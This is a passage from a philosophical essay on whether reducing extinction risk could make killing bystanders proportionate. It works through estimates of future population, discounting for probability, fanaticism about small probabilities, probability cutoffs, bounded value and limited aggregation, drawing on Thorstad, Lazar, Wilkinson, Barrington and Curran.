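Torres lists several reasons, proposed by other philosophers, why extinction might also be bad that are unrelated to how many people would have lived. Extinction would leave projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe unfinished. It would also remove the only beings who can act for moral reasons, if humanity is alone in the universe. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so the end of friendship, music and jokes would be a loss by the standards of anyone who values them now.

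In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) draws on Thomas Aquinas for three religious reasons against humanity causing its own extinction. Humanity would completely and irreversibly fail to fulfil its natural purpose, which includes having descendants. It would show pride by overestimating its control over its technology and making a decision about life and death on an enormous scale. It would also destroy the only bodily creatures made in God's image. Riedener concludes that Christians should strongly support work to reduce the risk, including research, peace efforts and asteroid defence.

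Hurka's restriction is a problem for some of these grounds. If speeding up science or inspiring great art does not make a war easier to justify, it is hard to see why the chance of finishing science should justify killing. One could reply that Hurka treats gains and losses differently, since he counts it against a war if it prevents the creation of great art, and the end of all art would be a far bigger loss. But this shows only that the loss counts against causing extinction, not that one may kill bystanders to prevent extinction.

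Pride is an even weaker reason to kill. On Aquinas's view, decisions about life and death belong to God, so someone who killed a million bystanders to save the species would themselves seem to be guilty of pride.

Even if these losses count towards proportionality, they need not remove the limit on harm. Suppose the end of civilisation is as bad as another 8 billion deaths. An act that lowers the risk by one percentage point could then be proportionate if it killed up to 160,000 people, rather than 80,000. To justify killing a billion, someone would have to argue that the loss is over 12,000 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Estimates of the future population would not help to show this.

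### How many future people there would be

Even someone who gives every future life full weight may overestimate how many there will be. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that more good lives make the world better, but argues that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high, partly because they ignore the other dangers humanity would still face.

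William MacAskill, for example, imagines 10 billion people per century for 500 million years, which makes 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. Thorstad asks how many there would be if humanity faced a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, close to what many longtermists estimate for this one. The chance of surviving one century is then 80 percent, the chance of surviving two is 64 percent, and so on. The expected number of future lives is:

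10 billion × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 40 billion

This is more than a million times smaller than MacAskill's figure. It already allows for the chance that humanity dies out this century. If humanity survives the century, the expected total is 50 billion lives, including this century's 10 billion. Lowering this century's extinction risk by one percentage point therefore saves 500 million lives in expectation.

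The next table applies Thorstad's method to permissible harm, again with a required ratio of 1,000.

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Deaths permitted for a one-point reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 50 billion | 500,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 trillion | 10 million |
| 0.1 percent | 10 trillion | 100 million |
| None for 500 million years | 5 × 10¹⁶ | no limit |

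If the risk stays at 20 percent, proportionality always limits how many people an act may kill to prevent extinction. Even if extinction were otherwise certain and the act were certain to prevent it, the act could kill no more than 50 million people, which is under 1 percent of the world's population. Deriving this limit doesn't require a view about whether future people can complain.

Thorstad also argues that reducing extinction risk by Bostrom's "one millionth of one percentage point" is much less modest than it sounds. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last for a billion years, so the reduction has to apply to the total risk over that period, and nobody alive today has much influence over the risks of the distant future. For humanity to have a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times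 lower than the usual estimates for this century.

Thorstad's remaining criticism is that the large estimates assume the population will stay near the number that the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers expect it to peak this century and then decline. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue, even if nothing kills humanity off. With 30 billion future people and the 8 billion now alive, a one-point reduction would permit 380,000 deaths.

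Even that is too many if future people count on both sides of the balance. With 8 billion people alive and 30 billion births to come, there are 3.75 future people for each person alive. If the population does not recover from the killing, each death means the loss of 4.75 lives on average, and the limit falls back to 80,000, the same as when only the living counted. This result does not apply to the largest estimates, which are based on the assumption that the population will grow back to what the planet can support, so that other people's descendants replace those of the dead.

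Thorstad's low figures depend on extinction risk staying high. Many longtermists believe the Time of Perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is unusually high now but will fall to a permanently low level. If each later century carried a risk of only 1 in 100,000, about 10¹⁵ lives would be at stake, and a one-point reduction this century would again remove the limit. Thorstad largely sets this hypothesis aside here and criticises it in other work.

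Rejecting the hypothesis as improbable does not keep the limit low if every possible future counts in proportion to its probability. A one-in-a-million chance that MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶ people will exist adds 50 billion expected lives, as many as Thorstad's method gives at a 20 percent risk. A 1 percent chance adds 500 trillion, and a one-point reduction in risk would then permit 5 billion deaths. To keep the limit low, one must either be almost certain that the future will not be that large or deny that such small chances justify killing in proportion to the number of lives at stake.

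## Discounting by the probability of success

Suppose a government learns that a secret laboratory abroad has made a virus that could kill everyone on Earth. Bombing the laboratory would also kill 10,000 people in the surrounding town. If extinction were certain without the bombing and impossible after it, the bombing would be proportionate at any required ratio of lives saved to lives lost up to about 800,000. But humanity might survive if nobody did anything, and it might die out even if the bombs destroyed the laboratory. The government can therefore credit the bombing only with the amount by which it lowers the probability of extinction, which is the net risk reduction.

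### Working out the net risk reduction

The bombing prevents extinction only if four conditions all hold. Suppose the government estimates them as follows.

- **The threat is real: 20 percent.** If nobody interfered, the virus would escape and kill everyone.
- **The bombing would stop it: 50 percent.** It would fail if the scientists kept samples somewhere else.
- **Nobody else would have stopped it: 40 percent.** The laboratory's own government might have closed it, or someone might have developed a vaccine in time.
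- **No similar threat would replace it: 50 percent.** Another laboratory might make the same virus and cause extinction anyway.

The last two figures multiply to 20 percent, which is the chance that stopping the virus would make a lasting difference. The probability that the bombing prevents extinction is therefore:

20% × 50% × 20% = 2%

The bombing could also cause extinction by scattering a virus that would otherwise have stayed inside the building. If the chance of this is 0.5 percent, the net risk reduction is 1.5 percentage points. If only living people count, that saves 120 million lives in expectation, so at a required ratio of 1,000 the government may kill up to 120,000 innocent people. Killing 10,000 is therefore proportionate. If the government had considered only the probability of the threat, it would have credited the bombing with reducing the risk by 20 percentage points and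 set the limit at 1.6 million deaths.

Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. For example, a laboratory that is really about to release a deadly virus probably leaves more evidence than one that only looks dangerous, so other governments are more likely to notice it. If the chance that nobody else would step in is 20 percent when the threat is real, rather than 40 percent, the bombing removes only 1 percentage point of risk.

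The third condition follows from McMahan's rule that only an act's own effects count. If the laboratory's government would have closed it next week anyway, the bombing prevents no harm. McMahan also counts indirect effects, so if the bombing led other countries to start secret virus programmes, the added risk would presumably count against it.

However, McMahan's account can leave out effects that change the net risk reduction. Suppose the bombing uses up aircraft that would otherwise have destroyed a second dangerous laboratory. The loss of those aircraft makes extinction more likely, which lowers the net risk reduction. McMahan would treat this as a lost opportunity and leave it out of the proportionality assessment, because the bombing does not cause the second threat.

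The fourth condition is the least clear, because postponing extinction has some value. If another laboratory released the same virus 30 years later, many people now alive would have gained decades of life. McMahan distinguishes the probability that a defence will work from how much of the harm it averts. A defence might have a 99 percent chance of averting all of a harm, or it might be certain to avert 99 percent of it.

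With extinction, these two kinds of effectiveness can differ greatly. Suppose everyone will die unless we act, and compare a 1 percent chance of saving all 8 billion people with the certainty of saving 80 million. Both options save 80 million living people in expectation. But the first leaves a 99 percent chance of extinction, while the second prevents extinction if the survivors can rebuild. Someone who counts only the living may be indifferent between them, but anyone who also counts later generations should strongly prefer the second.

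### When the act might cause extinction

If the chance that the bombing itself causes extinction is 3 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the bombing raises the overall risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. That amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now living, so the bombing would be disproportionate even if the town were empty.

Nobody can rescue the bombing by pointing out how terrible extinction would be. If *s* is the risk that the act removes, *b* is the risk that it adds, and *N* is the number of lives that extinction would cost, the expected number of lives saved is:

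(*s* − *b*) × *N*

A larger *N* increases both the good and the harm, so it cannot turn a negative result into a positive one. With 100 trillion future people at stake, the expected loss grows from 80 million lives to a trillion, so someone who cares more about extinction has more reason to oppose this bombing.

Simply subtracting *b* from *s* may be too generous, though. If the bombing released the virus, the government would have killed the virus's innocent victims, so the required ratio would seem to cover them too. With the original figures, the bombing in expectation prevents 160 million deaths and causes 40 million by releasing the virus. It therefore saves only four lives for each death, far short of the required 1,000. On this stricter method, the chance of causing extinction could be at most 1 in 50,000, even if the bombs killed nobody in the town.

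The best defence of subtraction is that the same people face both risks. A patient can sensibly accept an operation with a 0.5 percent chance of killing her if it removes a 2 percent chance of dying. Nobody thinks the operation must be a thousand times more likely to save her than to kill her. If the bombing likewise lowers the overall risk of death for everyone outside the town, it does not sacrifice any of them for the sake of others. But the bombs will kill the townspeople, so the required ratio still applies to their deaths.

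Unlike the patient, who agreed to her operation, 8 billion people have not agreed to the bombing. Someone who gives great weight to consent may therefore prefer the stricter method, which rules out almost any act with a noticeable chance of causing extinction. The analysis below uses subtraction because it is more favourable to harmful acts, and even then the case for the bombing is fragile.

### How small errors reverse the result

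The next table changes one or more of the government's estimates and leaves the others as they were.

| Change in the estimates | Risk removed | Risk added | Net risk reduction | Expected effect on living people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 120 million saved |
| Threat is 10 percent likely, not 20 | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 40 million saved |
| Threat is 5 percent likely | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | none | none |
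| All four conditions are 30 percent less likely | 0.48 points | 0.5 points | −0.02 points | 1.6 million killed |
| Chance of causing extinction is 2.5 percent | 2 points | 2.5 points | −0.5 points | 40 million killed |

In the fourth row, the threat is 14 percent likely rather than 20, the bombing has a 35 percent chance of stopping it rather than 50, and so on. None of these errors is large for a judgement about a secret laboratory, but together they remove three quarters of the benefit. Someone who slightly overestimates at every step can easily end up with a figure four times too high.

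Even the first factor can be far more uncertain than this. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 percent for an AI catastrophe is 100 times their imagined sceptic's figure. Suppose someone could act against the AI threat, and the other three conditions were as likely as they are for the laboratory. The act would reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000 on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate and by 1 in a million on the sceptic's. If the act also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, it would be beneficial on the first estimate and harmful on the second.

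An error matters less if it affects both the risk that the bombing removes and the risk that it adds. If the virus is only half as likely as estimated to be deadly enough to kill everyone, both risks fall by half, and the bombing still saves lives in expectation. An error that affects only one of these risks, such as overestimating how likely the virus is to escape if nobody bombs the laboratory, can reverse the result.

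It is also a mistake to use the likeliest value of each factor. Suppose the government's engineers disagree about whether the explosion would destroy the virus. The government thinks it 70 percent likely that the bombing has a 0.5 percent chance of causing extinction, and 30 percent likely that the chance is 6 percent. The average is 2.15 percent, which is more than the 2 percentage points of risk that the bombing removes. The government would therefore be wrong to bomb, even though the likeliest value, 0.5 percent, would make the bombing look worthwhile.

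### Expected harm and expected good

So far, an uncertain rescue has counted in proportion to its probability. Patrick Tomlin (2019) argues in *Subjective proportionality* that this is too simple. He notes that philosophers writing about self-defence and war often assume that defenders know exactly what threat they face and what their options will achieve, although no real defender does. The natural way to allow for uncertainty is to compare expected harm with expected good instead of actual harm with actual good. Tomlin rejects this calculation and begins to develop a more sophisticated account.

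Judgments about attackers already suggest a problem with discounting by probability. Rodin holds that the less likely someone is to cost you anything, the less money you may take from him, but that the force you may use against a man who makes you play Russian roulette does not shrink with the chance that you will be shot. If Rodin is right, multiplying by the probability gives the correct limit for some harms and the wrong one for others.

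When the victims are bystanders, the worry is that the calculation permits too much. Suppose, in an example that is not Tomlin's, that two acts will each certainly kill five bystanders. The first is certain to save 10,000 people. The second has a 1 percent chance of saving a million people and will otherwise save nobody. Both save 10,000 people in expectation, so they count as equally proportionate. Many people would find the second much harder to justify, because it will almost certainly kill the five without saving anyone.

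Bombing the laboratory resembles the second act. It has a 2 percent chance of preventing extinction and a 0.5 percent chance of causing it. In the remaining 97.5 percent of cases, it kills 10,000 people and does not affect whether humanity survives.

### Certain deaths and speculative rescues

In *Risky Killing*, Seth Lazar (2017) gives a reason to treat near-certain killing as especially serious. He imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building to clear the site and kills Bruce, trapped inside. In one version, the building is silent and she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that anyone is in there. In another, she hears a voice that could be a television but puts the chance at 80 percent. Lazar argues that in the second case Allie wrongs Bruce more gravely, as well as being more blameworthy.

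His first argument is about respect. By going ahead at 80 percent, Allie treats avoiding an innocent death as worth at most 1.25 times the benefit of clearing the site. At 1 percent, she treats it as worth at most 100 times that benefit. Even 100 times may be too little, but it undervalues Bruce far less.

The second argument is about security, by which Lazar means being safe from wrongful harm without relying on luck. When Allie accepts an 80 percent risk, she shows that she would also have gone ahead at any lower risk. People near her building therefore depend more on luck than if she had been willing to accept at most 1 percent. Lazar thinks Bruce has this complaint even though he dies in both versions. Lazar extends the view to intentional killing. If Allie spins the barrel of a 1,000-chamber gun and shoots Bruce dead, she wrongs him more gravely when she has loaded 999 chambers than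 when she has loaded one.

Counting expected deaths already gives a certain death 100 times the weight of a 1 percent risk of death. Lazar's view suggests that a certain death should get even more weight, because a certain killing is also a worse wrong than an unlikely one. He adds that it is harder for other reasons to override a graver wrong. The government knows that its bombs will kill innocent people in the town, so a required ratio suited to unlikely accidents would be too low.

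The argument from respect has less force here than against Allie, who risks a life for an ordinary commercial gain. The bombing saves 120 million living people in expectation, or 12,000 for each person it kills, so a government could order it while valuing a townsperson's life as highly as anyone else's. But the argument from security still applies. The townspeople's survival depends on how the government estimates a threat they did not create, and everyone who lives near a suspicious laboratory has reason to feel less safe.

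Lazar extends his view to uncertainty about who is innocent. Suppose Allie kills a man on a roof because she thinks he may be a sniper, but he is holding a camera with a long lens. She wrongs him more gravely if she thought it only 20 percent likely that he was a sniper than if she was 99 percent sure. In Lazar's view, the wrong grows faster and faster as the probability of innocence rises.

The scientists in the laboratory may be in the photographer's position. If they are liable only when the virus would have killed people, a government that thinks the threat 20 percent likely must think it at least 80 percent likely that they are not liable. The low probability then counts against the bombing twice, because it reduces the expected good and makes it more likely that the scientists are innocent too. One could reply that knowingly exposing humanity to such a risk is enough for liability,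 whether or not the virus would have escaped. Rodin's view of Russian roulette supports this reply, since he holds that a man who forces you to play is liable even if the chamber turns out to be empty.

On Lazar's account, the gravity of the wrong depends on what the killer sincerely and sanely believed, even if the belief was foolish. If Allie hears a human cry in central London and sincerely takes it for a bushbaby, her act does not express the indifference of someone who recognised the cry, but her sincerity does not make her estimate any better. Similarly, a government that carelessly underestimates the chance of releasing the virus may show its victims less disrespect than one that knows the danger and goes ahead, but its estimate does not show that the bombing is proportionate.

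This leaves open whether one certain death should count the same as one life saved in expectation. The case for counting them equally is clearest when the same choice recurs often. An ambulance service that follows a rule saving ten lives in expectation per emergency can be confident of saving about a thousand over a hundred emergencies. The choice does not recur in this way when the threat is extinction. The government will bomb this laboratory once, and by far the most likely result is that the deaths achieve nothing.

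A defender of equal terms can reply that the low chance of success has already reduced the benefit from 8 billion lives to 120 million, so counting it again would be unfair to the people the bombing might save. The defender can add that refusing to act also gambles with their lives. This reply is strong if the 1.5 percentage points rest on good evidence, such as tests of the virus and a record of leaks from similar laboratories. It is much weaker if the figure is based on guesses, since the presumption against harming people requires the government to show that the benefit is large enough.

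One alternative to multiplying by probabilities is to require confidence. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) considers a threshold for killing under uncertainty modelled on the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If such a threshold applied to success, the bombing would not meet it. But the threshold would also forbid killing one bystander for an 80 percent chance of saving a million people, which seems much too strict. Lazar concludes that the threshold approach faces insurmountable obstacles, and that philosophers who believe in constraints would do better to build them into decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty.

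One way to do this is to keep the calculation but require a higher ratio when the deaths are near-certain and the rescue is speculative. If the required ratio rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the limit for the bombing would fall from 120,000 deaths to 12,000. Killing 10,000 people would still be proportionate, though only just. Counting 100 trillion future people would raise the limit to 150 million, even at the higher ratio. A tenfold increase in the ratio therefore matters if only living people count, but does little to limit the permitted deaths on the larger estimates of the future population.

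### Accepting a lower chance of success

The government may also have a less deadly plan that is slightly less likely to work. McMahan describes a rescuer who faces a similar choice. He thinks she should kill all ten attackers, with a 99 percent chance of saving their victims, rather than kill two bystanders to make success certain.

Even so, a defender should sometimes harm a bystander instead of an attacker. In another of McMahan's cases, a victim can kill her attacker or stop him in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. She should bruise the bystander. Similarly, a government might do better to quarantine the town for a month than to kill every scientist in the laboratory, even though the quarantine would do some harm to innocent people.

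Suppose commandos could raid the laboratory instead of bombing it. The raid would kill 100 townspeople and reduce the risk of extinction by 1.4 percentage points. The bombing would kill 9,900 more people and reduce the risk by another 0.1 percentage points. If only living people count, the extra reduction saves 8 million lives in expectation, or about 800 for each extra death. If proportionality requires saving at least 1,000 lives for each person killed, that is too few, so the government must choose the raid and accept the lower chance of success.

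With more than two plans, McMahan suggests taking the least harmful one as the default and comparing the others with it one at a time. If another plan is morally better, it becomes the new default. He recognises a difficulty with this method. Even if the raid is better than sending inspectors and the bombing is better than the raid, the bombing might not be better than sending inspectors, because a consideration that is irrelevant to the first two comparisons may matter in the third. He thinks other ways of ranking several plans may face the same problem.

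The more practical difficulty is that the comparison depends on very small differences. If the bombing's advantage over the raid were 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would save about 1,600 people for each extra death and would pass. If the raid were more effective, the extra deaths would achieve nothing. No government could estimate the chance of extinction from a secret laboratory to within a tenth of a percentage point, but it could be nearly certain that bombing the town would kill thousands more people than the raid. It should choose the raid unless it has strong evidence that the bombing works substantially better.

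## Very small reductions in the risk of extinction

Most acts that affect the risk of extinction change it by far less than a tenth of a percentage point. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that NASA's asteroid survey lowered the risk by about 1 in 3 billion. If 10²⁴ future people are at stake, even that reduction saves more than 300 trillion lives in expectation, so an equally effective act could kill a billion people and still save over 300,000 expected lives for each death. Someone who finds this absurd can deny either that so small a chance is worth so much or that the tiny benefits to each person add up to a reason for killing anyone.

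### Fanaticism about small probabilities

*Fanaticism about small probabilities* is the view that any tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than a certain modest good. (Political fanaticism, the willingness to commit grave wrongs for a cause, is a different matter.) *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can fund either a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist. A fanatic would fund the research even if the odds were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The number of lives need not be infinite, since for any probability above zero some finite number would be large enough.

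*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) extends the definition to bad outcomes, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Extinction can fall under either half of the definition, as the disaster or as the loss of an enormous good.

Anyone who ranks options by expected value and puts no upper limit on value must be a fanatic. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is hard to avoid even for people who don't rank options that way. In the paper's example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil then offers a series of trades. Each new ticket is good for ten times as many years but is 0.1 percent less likely to work.

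| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8 percent |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37 percent |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a good one, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features:

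- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The last ticket is better than the first, or would be if it offered enough years.
- **Timidity.** At some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff, however large.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

The same series of steps applies to killing. McMahan would let someone kill five people to save 10,000. A 99.9 percent chance of saving 100,000 seems to justify killing five at least as well, and a 99.8 percent chance of saving a million seems to justify it even more strongly. If every step holds, the series eventually justifies killing five people even when doing so will almost certainly save nobody.

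Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns people who reject fanaticism and judge options by the total value in the world, including past events. Suppose such a person denies that some tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives is better than saving one life for sure. She doesn't know how good or bad life was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which ended over 3,000 years ago, so she is also unsure how much value the world contains in total. If her uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one life barely affects her chance of reaching any given total. The gamble then gives her at least as high a chance of reaching each total as saving one life does, and a higher chance of reaching some.

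An option with that property is better according to stochastic dominance, a principle almost everyone accepts, so she must now prefer the gamble. But suppose she spent years on archaeology and learned exactly how much value the Indus Valley had contained. She would then be comparing the original options with the same known amount added to both, and Wilkinson argues that adding a constant shouldn't change her ranking. Whatever amount she discovered, she would go back to denying that the gamble is better. She therefore has to accept a judgement that she knows she would abandon after any discovery. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

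The argument has less force against a limit on killing than against a theory of what is best. On McMahan's account, proportionality counts only what the act itself causes or prevents, so the Indus Valley is irrelevant. One can also agree with Wilkinson that the gamble is better and still deny that anyone may kill a bystander to take it. The devil's trades are harder to answer in these ways, because they involve only the act's own effects.

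Rejecting fanaticism may not help much in any case. Fanaticism is a claim about every probability, however small, so someone could reject it by ignoring a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ no matter what was at stake, and still give full weight to a chance of one in a million. With 100 trillion future people and a required ratio of 1,000, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction would be enough to justify killing 100,000 people.

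### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a simple way to avoid fanaticism, which is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714. Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy only for someone who can repeat her gambles many times. People have only one short life, so they will almost certainly never win a gamble with a tiny chance of success.

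Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the world goes, which depends on the choices of many people. If enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. This is a reasonable reply about donations, but repetition makes the case for killing worse. Suppose 80,000 different acts each lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and each kills the 100,000 people that the formula permits. Each act may look proportionate on its own, but together they would kill 8 billion people, the world's whole population, to reduce the risk of extinction by 8 percentage points.

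A cutoff would block all 80,000 acts, but its verdicts depend on how one divides up the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) shows in *Deontological decision theory*. Suppose two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile, and both ignore any possibility less likely than 0.3 percent. Boris's missile has a 0.4 percent chance of malfunctioning and killing 100 civilians, so he may not test it. Doris's missile is just as likely to malfunction, but it would hit one of two buildings, killing either 99 people or 101. Each possibility has a 0.2 percent chance, so Doris ignores both and fires.

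Any danger can be divided into possibilities that each fall below the cutoff. A government that ignores possibilities below 0.1 percent could split a 0.5 percent chance of releasing a deadly virus into ten possibilities of 0.05 percent, one for each direction in which the wind might carry it, and ignore them all. Lowering the cutoff whenever someone divides the possibilities more finely does not solve the problem. In another of Barrington's cases, a commander may test a missile because a malfunction is just unlikely enough to ignore. He then learns that a successful test will also win him one of a great many prizes. Winning any particular prize is so unlikely that he must lower the cutoff to take any successful test into account. With the lower cutoff he can no longer ignore the malfunction, so the added prize makes the test impermissible.

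Cutoffs also hide differences that matter. Suppose a driver ignores the small chance of hitting someone on her way to work, and her car has a device that will set off all the world's nuclear warheads if she hits anyone. Barrington points out that the driver would be as willing to drive this car as an ordinary one. A rule meant to stop people from killing for the sake of tiny reductions in extinction risk would therefore also let them run tiny risks of causing extinction.

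Beckstead and Thomas suggest, but do not endorse, a better version that they call tail discounting. It ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties, rather than ignoring each unlikely outcome separately. With a cutoff of 0.3 percent, Boris and Doris would each set aside the worst 0.3 percent of possibilities. Both would be left with a 0.1 percent chance of killing about 100 people, so they would get nearly the same answer.

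However, this version would permit many of the acts it was supposed to stop, because tail discounting excludes unlikely threats, whereas the objection was to small effects on any threat, however likely. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and killing 100,000 people would lower it by one in a million. If the government ignores the worst 0.1 percent of possibilities, a risk of about 9.9 percent remains, and the act still lowers it by one in a million. By contrast, if the risk were only 1 in 10,000, even eliminating it would count only as a tie-breaker.

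One could apply the cutoff to the probability that the act makes the difference between survival and extinction. An act that lowers the risk by one in a million would then get no credit, whatever the initial risk. But each of a million harmless acts that lowered the risk by that amount would also get no credit, even if together they would save humanity from certain extinction.

A cutoff may be more useful for estimating how many future people there will be. Ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 would keep a one-in-a-million chance of MacAskill's enormous future from outweighing Thorstad's low totals, but it would not exclude a 1 percent chance of the same future. Few people would want to ignore a 1 percent chance of anything important. Wilkinson cites a study in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, and he treats this as a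 mistake.

### An upper limit on value

Another timid view is that value is bounded, meaning that additional good lives add less and less value and the total never passes some maximum. If the years on the devil's ticket are already worth close to the maximum, ten times as many are worth hardly more, and it makes sense to refuse the next trade.

Suppose the value of humanity's future can never exceed that of saving a trillion lives. At a required ratio of 1,000, an act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million may kill up to 1,000 people, and one that lowers it by a percentage point may kill up to 10 million. An act that is certain to prevent an otherwise certain extinction could justify at most a billion deaths. These limits are very high, but they stay the same whether the future holds 10¹⁶ people or 10⁵².

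Beckstead and Thomas object that a bound on value makes the importance of helping people depend on remote events. If enough wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the value of the universe may already be close to the maximum, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add only trivial value. They show that every timid theory has a version of this problem. For example, an option that would create a trillion times as many lives as another, with a trillion times the probability, may not count as better, just because some other lives might exist in a galaxy that nobody here can affect.

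A bounded scale also creates a difficulty for proportionality. If all lives go on the same scale, the value of bystanders' lives shrinks along with that of the people saved. In a universe close to the maximum, killing a million people would make almost no difference to the total. Protecting bystanders would require bounding the good that an act achieves while counting every death it causes in full. That rule is coherent, and it need not depend on distant galaxies, because it counts only the act's own effects. But somebody has to choose the maximum, and a maximum of a trillion lives has no more basis than a required ratio of 1,000.

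Monton himself doubts that a bound addresses the underlying problem. In an example that Barrington describes, someone with 1,000 days left to live can stake 999 of them on a series of coin tosses. The prize starts at two days and doubles with each toss until the coin lands heads, up to 999 tosses. Her expected winnings equal her stake, but she has a seven in eight chance of being left with fewer than ten days. Monton thinks it would be foolish to play. He also denies that the value of extra days is bounded, so he needs another explanation of why she should refuse.

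There is also a position between fanaticism and its denial. According to a summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues that sceptics of fanaticism should favour incomplete preferences, on which neither the long shot nor the safe option need be better. A donor could then reasonably choose either. Killing for a long shot would be harder to justify, because there is a presumption against harming people, and the killer overcomes it only if the good she might do is clearly better than the good of leaving her victims alone.

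### Ten patients and 100 million people

All of these proposals change the value of a small chance of saving many people. *Limited aggregation* instead restricts which claims one may add together. On this view, many small claims may outweigh a large one only if each is serious enough compared with it. Curran gives the example of a bystander who can stop a train before it runs over an unconscious man, but doing so will make all the passengers late. She must stop the train however many passengers there are, because being late is too trivial to weigh against a death. By contrast, saving ten people from quadriplegia may outweigh saving one person from death.

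Curran applies this to a philanthropist named Arthur, who has two ways to spend his money.

- He can pay for an operation for ten patients, who will certainly die without it and almost certainly survive with it.
- He can fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people. Everyone there faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve it to five in ten million.

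The research saves 50 lives in expectation and the operation saves 10, but Curran argues that anyone who accepts limited aggregation must choose the operation.

*Ex ante claims* depend on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each patient gains almost a full chance of survival, whereas each of the 100 million gains one chance in two million. Curran uses her Sacrifice Test to decide whether the smaller claims count. Under this test, a claim to avoid a harm is relevant only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer that harm when suffering it would spare someone else the larger one. For example, a man who sees a child choking across a dangerous road must cross to help, even at a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Since he may not refuse so small a risk, the 100 million people's claims to avoid such risks are irrelevant to the claims of the patients, who will otherwise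 die.

*Ex post claims* depend on what happens to whoever turns out to be affected. The catastrophe would kill everybody in the country or nobody, and there is a 99.99995 percent chance that funding the research will save no one. Arthur therefore cannot tell the ten patients that he expects to save 50 others by letting them die. Curran discounts each of the 100 million claims by the improbability that the research will make a difference, which makes them as weak as they were ex ante, so the patients win again. The research would win if each inhabitant faced an independent risk, because Arthur could then expect about 50 more deaths without it, and it doesn't matter ex post which 50 people are saved.

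One could instead decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. Each of the 100 million would then have a claim against death, as serious as any patient's, and their combined claims would favour the research even after discounting. Curran rejects this order because it would make ordinary life impossible. A new flight path, for example, might save many travellers time but give the only inhabitant of a remote island a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane. If his possible death counted in full when deciding relevance, no amount of convenience could justify the route.

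She also answers the objection that real threats may be much more likely than one in a million. What makes the claims weak is how little the research changes each person's risk, so lowering a risk from 20 percent to 19.99995 percent would generate claims just as weak. (She allows that people who face a high risk may be badly off and so deserve some extra weight.)

Curran is not sure that this counts against reducing catastrophic risks. The same reasoning would seem to rule out much ordinary spending to prepare for natural disasters, and some readers will take that as a reason to reject limited aggregation. She suggests that no moral theory may be able to protect the man on the track and also let people attend to catastrophic risks.

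### Claims that depend on how things turn out

Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, argues that nobody has yet found a workable ex post version of limited aggregation. One natural version, which considers only the claim of whoever would be worst off in each possible outcome, would treat a risk of killing everyone much like an equal risk of killing one person. Steuwer therefore concentrates on a version that considers everyone's claims in each possible state of the world, and asks whether a claim's relevance depends only on the other claims in the same state or also on claims in other states.

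Suppose a claim's relevance in a state depends only on the claims it competes with in that state. Anne is trapped in a mine, and the money for her rescue could instead cure a huge number of sore throats. If she is certainly alive, the sore throats are irrelevant. Now add a tiny chance that she is already dead. In that state she has no claim, so the sore throats have nothing to compete with and become relevant. Discounting them for the tiny chance makes them weaker, but with enough sufferers they add up to more than Anne's life. Even a tiny doubt about whether she is alive, which we would always have, would then justify abandoning her.

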